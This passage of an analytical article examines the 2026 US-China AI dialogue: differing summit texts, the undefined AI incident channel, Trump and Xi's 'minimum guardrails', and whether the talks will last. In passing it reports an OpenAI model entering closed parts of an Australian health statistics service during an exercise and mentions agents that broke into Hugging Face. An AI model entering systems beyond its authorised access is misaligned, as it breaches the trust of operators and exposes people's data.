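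It was the first session under the trade mechanism, but officials had already met in Geneva in 2024. Li Yan, who heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at CICIR, a think tank under China's Ministry of State Security, described the new dialogue in HK01 as continuing what Xi and Biden began in 2023. But the Americans who went to Geneva belonged to a previous administration, and the new dialogue has different leaders and ministries on both sides. What the two delegations learned about each other in 2024 has therefore probably been of little use since.

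### The two September texts

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published a list of results on the 26th. The American list was a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported its AI content in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese list, as CCTV News published it, has eight points, of which AI is the seventh.

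| Subject | Chinese text | American text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI | To meet on the risks and benefits of SI |
| Next meeting | In November | By November |
| Incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents |
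| Terminology | Uses "artificial intelligence" throughout | Says the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" |

The two texts differ only in what they call the technology. That is encouraging, since after the Beijing summit only one government had announced a dialogue. But it is easy to agree on so little. Neither text commits a government to share particular information, sets a deadline for sending a warning, or limits what a company may build.

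Trump wrote on social media that Xi had seemed to like his term "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's Foreign Ministry replied that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, and that all parties could discuss the matter further and seek consensus. The reply neither contradicted Trump nor adopted his term, and Chinese officials have continued to say "AI".

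Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people, so a channel for "SI incidents", taken literally, would not cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The White House clearly means AI in general, so the two governments can probably work with different words in practice. But they have not yet agreed on a name for the technology, and they would still need a shared definition of an incident.

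Three days after the summit, a foreign reporter suggested to the Chinese Foreign Ministry that the new arrangement reflected the American approach. The reporter, whose question Sputnik's Chinese service published in full, said that China had long favoured multilateral cooperation and broad principles, whereas Washington wanted something limited to safety and warnings. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not say whether China was changing its position. He repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel and described the bilateral dialogue as part of a stable relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

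The reporter's point was reasonable, because the September agreement looks much more like what Washington wanted. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese analysts fear a two-country framework would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries. Others doubt that American promises will last, since Congress or a later president could abandon them. Both concerns would lead Beijing to prefer an arrangement it could leave easily.

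The summit changed the tone of Chinese commentary. Yuyuan Tantian, the CCTV-linked account that had warned that safety talks might become a form of containment, wrote on 27 September that the two countries needed to fight side by side against AI misuse and loss of control. Lianhe Zaobao reported this alongside Trump's remark that he did not want to "integrate" the two countries' AI programmes and that America should keep its advantage. The account's change of tone is better evidence of what the leadership wanted readers to hear that week than of a change in anyone's beliefs.

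### What the incident channel still lacks

By mid-November the U.S. and Chinese governments had not said publicly which incidents would require a warning, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after receiving an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The threshold is hard to set because "AI incident" can mean very different things. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The government whose laboratory caused an accident would be the one to admit it, but the complaint about an attack would come from the victim, because a government whose own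 hackers were responsible is unlikely to send a warning.

In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian health statistics service that were closed to the public. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen any individual's records. If the service had been Chinese, the incident would have required a warning under a rule based on unauthorised access, but not under one based on serious harm.

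The standard He and Bessent reportedly discussed in New York, an effect on national security, leaves even more to judgement. China's idea of national security covers politics and culture as well as defence, so a Chinese official might want a warning about a fake video of a leader that an American official would regard as an ordinary online prank.

Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need its own technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. The obvious American choice is CAISI, the government's testing centre. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, while the Treasury leads the dialogue. Treasury staff would have more access to Bessent but would know less about what an escaped agent can do. As Triolo said, both countries also need reporting rules for companies, or the staff may have no information to send.

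The missing procedure may matter most in the first hours of a crisis. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, welcomed the channel but noted that the two governments share no understanding of how to respond to an alert. It is unclear how Washington would persuade Beijing that it was not attacking if American agents got into sensitive Chinese systems. The governments could at least agree in advance how soon to reply to an alert.

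### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American organisation that promotes contacts between the two countries, that Washington and Beijing were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents. The Russian state agency Sputnik reported his remarks in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Officials were therefore still building the channel more than six weeks after the summit.

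He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Sharing testing methods would go further than exchanging views and incident warnings, and could reveal more. But EconoTimes pointed out that China's public summary did not list these subjects. Beijing may well have agreed to discuss them without saying so, but until it confirms this, they can only be counted as subjects the Americans hope to discuss.

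### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its controls on AI chips.

Reports that Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI come from an interview Trump gave to NBC. He said they both thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails, but "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At the White House the next day, he called them "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply.

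The official Chinese account is more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI "under human control". Xi had said much the same in Shanghai in July. His words are compatible with guardrails but do not confirm that he agreed to any. The two accounts show at most that both presidents spoke in favour of some control over AI.

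Trump's other remarks in Shenzhen make it harder to tell what he meant by guardrails. He told the regional summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Perhaps he distinguishes global rules from a personal arrangement with Xi. He also had a domestic reason to sound careful, because a growing number of technology outages in the United States had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, according to KJZZ.

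Bessent, a member of the US government, made a more specific claim on 20 November, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks mentions this agreement. Bessent may be reporting the conversation accurately, but Beijing could later deny that Xi promised anything, or say that he meant something narrower.

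Even Bessent's words leave room for disagreement. The Straits Times quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". The first phrase would require a person to be involved even when a drone chooses a single target, while the second might let the drone choose as long as a person had ordered the operation. Neither phrase makes clear whether the person must make the decision or only approve what the machine recommends.

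Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. He agreed with the understanding Bessent described, but warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI's advice. An army seeking that speed has a strong reason to interpret "involved" as loosely as it can. The 2024 nuclear statement covers far fewer decisions, but both presidents affirmed it, and it specifies which decision must stay with humans.

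### The round reported for 27 November

Both September texts promised another exchange in November. The presidents met on the 19th and may have regarded their own conversation as fulfilling that promise, but Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed a separate round for 27 November. It said officials were working out the agenda and participants within the framework of the trade consultations.

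There is no known record that this round took place or of anything it decided. News coverage up to 25 November, two days before it was due, does not report that either government had confirmed the date. China's Commerce Ministry announced the September session only after it had happened, so the lack of a record does not show that the November round failed or that officials cancelled it. By contrast, a new working group on agricultural trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the ministry soon published a short account of its discussions, according to UA.News' *China and US hold first agricultural trade talks*.

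### Whether the talks are durable or only cheap

The talks have continued through several disputes. American security agencies published their accusations about distillation on 8 September, and Bessent and He were discussing AI within two weeks. Beijing threatened countermeasures over the new chip rule of 16 November, yet Xi called for cooperation on AI safety three days after the rule. Both governments may now value the channel enough to protect it from their other disputes. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, described the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability more lasting.

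Alternatively, the talks may have survived because they require so little of either government. Beijing would gain almost nothing by cancelling talks about risks and benefits in protest at a chip rule, and it would lose a regular chance to complain to Bessent about the rule. Washington can tighten controls and keep talking because the controls break no promise it has made.

Under either explanation, we would expect the talks to continue after new chip curbs, so by the Bayesian reasoning described earlier, their survival is weak evidence for one over the other. Both explanations could also be right, since an arrangement that requires little of either government may last for that reason.

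However, the Geneva talks also required little of either government, and they stopped. They ended because a new administration had other priorities and neither government had anything in place that depended on another meeting, not because of a chip rule. The present dialogue depends heavily on Trump, Xi, Bessent and He, who have met often in 2026. It has not yet been tested by the departure of any of them, a crisis over Taiwan, or an incident that one side would rather hide.

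The earliest useful test is probably domestic legislation. If the United States or China passed a law that required AI companies to report serious incidents to the government, and allowed officials to share that information with the other country, it would be making a political sacrifice so that the channel could work. A warning that embarrassed the country sending it would be even better evidence.

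McGuire said after the September summit that its limited results may already be close to the most that the current relationship can support. He thought the dialogue could still help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. This is much less than the mutual constraints he had proposed earlier in the year, although that proposal was a goal rather than a forecast. Kyle Chan of Brookings likewise considers a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

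The record since September supports McGuire. The Shenzhen meeting produced two promises that nobody has defined or written down, and one of them concerns the military use of AI and would not slow its development. But what the current relationship can support may change. In the same HK01 article, Li Yan described the competition as a prisoner's dilemma in which every call to slow down makes everyone go faster, because nobody wants to stop alone. Li then wrote that China and the United States would set an important example for the world if they could find a way to control the pace of development together. Chinese experts had previously asked mostly for talks, warnings and shared tests. Li proposed no way to do this, and the statement does not bind the government, but Li heads a state think tank's technology institute and was willing to publish it.

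### Safety inside the trade talks

Bessent and He are powerful officials with direct access to their presidents, and they would have to keep meeting even if nobody were worried about AI. That gives the dialogue a regular place on their schedules, which the Geneva talks never had. Both governments are also reluctant to abandon the trade talks because they want concessions from them, such as lower tariffs for China and rare earths for American manufacturers.

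But a trade dispute could now interrupt the AI dialogue as well. The trade truce expires in January 2027, after a two-month extension. On 25 November Beijing urged Washington to keep trade relations stable after reports that the United States was preparing new tariffs on China and other countries, according to CNA's *China warns US against imposing new tariffs*. If the truce collapsed and He and Bessent stopped meeting, the AI talks could stop too. The governments could protect the incident channel by putting it under technical agencies that stay in contact whether or not there is a trade deal.

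The choice of negotiators is also a risk. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted both countries to send senior officials together with technical experts. Bessent and He are senior, but it is unknown whether either has brought experts. Officials who spend most of a meeting on soybeans and tariffs may also have little time to discuss what counts as a loss of control.

Bargaining could damage both safety and trust. A government might withhold a warning about an AI incident until it won lower tariffs or got a company removed from a blacklist. It could also exaggerate its worry about AI to win larger concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore want export controls kept out of the safety talks. They also warn Washington against using those talks to make China give up open-weight models, which Beijing would see as an indirect attempt to hold back its industry. McGuire, who favours much tighter export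 controls, agrees that the dialogue should not cover them.

This separation makes good sense for incident warnings, which benefit both countries even if neither gets anything else in return, but less sense for limits on AI development. China has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it in second place unless it gets something in return, and chips and an end to blacklisting are among the things it wants most. The trade talks are the one official forum where He and Bessent could discuss such an exchange. Neither government has reported offering one.
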